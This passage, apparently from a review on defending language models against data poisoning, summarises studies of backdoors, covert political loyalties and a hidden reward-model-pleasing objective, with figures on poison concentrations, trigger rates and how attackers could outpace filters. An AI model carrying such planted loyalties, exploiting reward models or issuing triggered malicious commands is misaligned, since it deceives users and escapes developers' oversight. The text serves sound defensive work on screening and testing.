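Much of this precision came from counterexamples in which the model declined to help. When Lamerton and Roger left these out, the 7-billion-parameter model acted on its loyalty in 22% of conversations where the user's views didn't call for it, and for the wrong politician in 19%. Documents that only describe an AI's loyalty contain few such counterexamples, so a loyalty learned from them might spread to other conversations and become easier to notice. This is a guess, and there is some evidence against it, since Hu's documents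 taught a fixed command very precisely.

These loyalties came from conversations, not documents. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty survived when poisoned conversations were diluted to only 3% of the fine-tuning data, but they did no further training afterwards, so their result doesn't show whether it survives later post-training.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on synthetic documents about supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use, and then on examples that exploited those flaws. The model acquired a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Because the examples came after the documents, the experiment can't show whether the documents alone would have produced the objective, or whether an objective produced that way would have lasted.

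No published study appears to have trained a model only on documents describing a hidden objective or covert loyalty, then put it through SFT, preference training and RL. Hu and colleagues trained on documents alone and then ran all three stages, but they tested a fixed command. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether general dispositions persisted through SFT and DPO, while OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether they persisted through SFT and one kind of RL each. The evidence that covert loyalties could enter a model through web text is therefore indirect.

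### Which data to screen

Hu's results suggest that when developers screen data for poison, ordinary prose needs at least as much attention as the planted chat transcripts used in most earlier attacks, particularly prose that describes what an AI system does when a certain string, name or place appears. Zhang and colleagues expected filters to miss their product and prompt-repeating attacks too, because both used plain English with none of the usual signs of junk.

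Random checks won't find poison at these concentrations. A corpus of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents if they are as long, on average, as the poisoned documents in Souly's experiments. If 250 of them are poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 620,000 on average to find one. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random samples from each fine-tuning set, and this detected the poison even when it made up only 3% of the set. That is still about 20,000 times the concentration in the training data of Souly's largest model. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check completely.

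An automatic filter for pretraining data would have to read every document, but many false alarms would be acceptable, because mistakenly discarding 0.1% of clean documents would do the developer almost no harm. A filter that caught 90% of the poison would leave 25 of 250 documents, well below the number that worked. An attacker could respond by planting ten times as many, so filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

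Text added late in training deserves the closest check, partly because less clean text follows it and partly because untriggered documents about misbehaving AI did lasting harm only when they came late. Developers should also check the public datasets they use for SFT and preference training, where a few dozen examples can plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where each piece of data came from, which would let a developer trace a problem and remove its source.

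### When and where to test

Screening will miss some poisoned data, so the developer also has to test the model, and the timing of the test affects the result. In Hu's experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command on 3% of triggered prompts before SFT and on 56% after it. SFT taught the model only the format in which it could express a backdoor it already had. A developer who tested the base model and relied on post-training to make it safer would have underestimated the risk. Sanderson's results are a reason to test after the whole sequence as well as after each stage.

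Benign fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. Training on clean examples removed the backdoors that Souly's team placed early in fine-tuning, but training on ordinary mathematics data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own work therefore needs to test it again rather than rely on the developer's results.

Tests also have to go beyond chat, because the malicious command is harmless as text in a chat window. Capability scores did not reveal the backdoor either, since Hu's poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Repeated attempts also help. The agent with the ordinary-path backdoor issued the command on 51% of single attempts, but it did so at least once on 93% of prompts given 32 tries. With the rare string, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% risk, 32 tries would have produced the command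 on about 44% of them, so the behaviour was evidently concentrated in a small share of prompts. A tester looking for such rare behaviour would learn more from trying many different prompts than from trying a few prompts many times.

Testing can't cover every possible trigger, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does before its actions take effect. A developer can run the agent in a restricted environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve risky commands. These checks work even when nobody knows the trigger, but they help less against biased answers or covert loyalties, where no single action looks dangerous.

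Zhang and colleagues also propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several known poisoning rates, and measure them at the end of the training pipeline. Because the developer would know the trigger and the exact amount of poison, this would show how much poison a behaviour needs to survive that developer's training.
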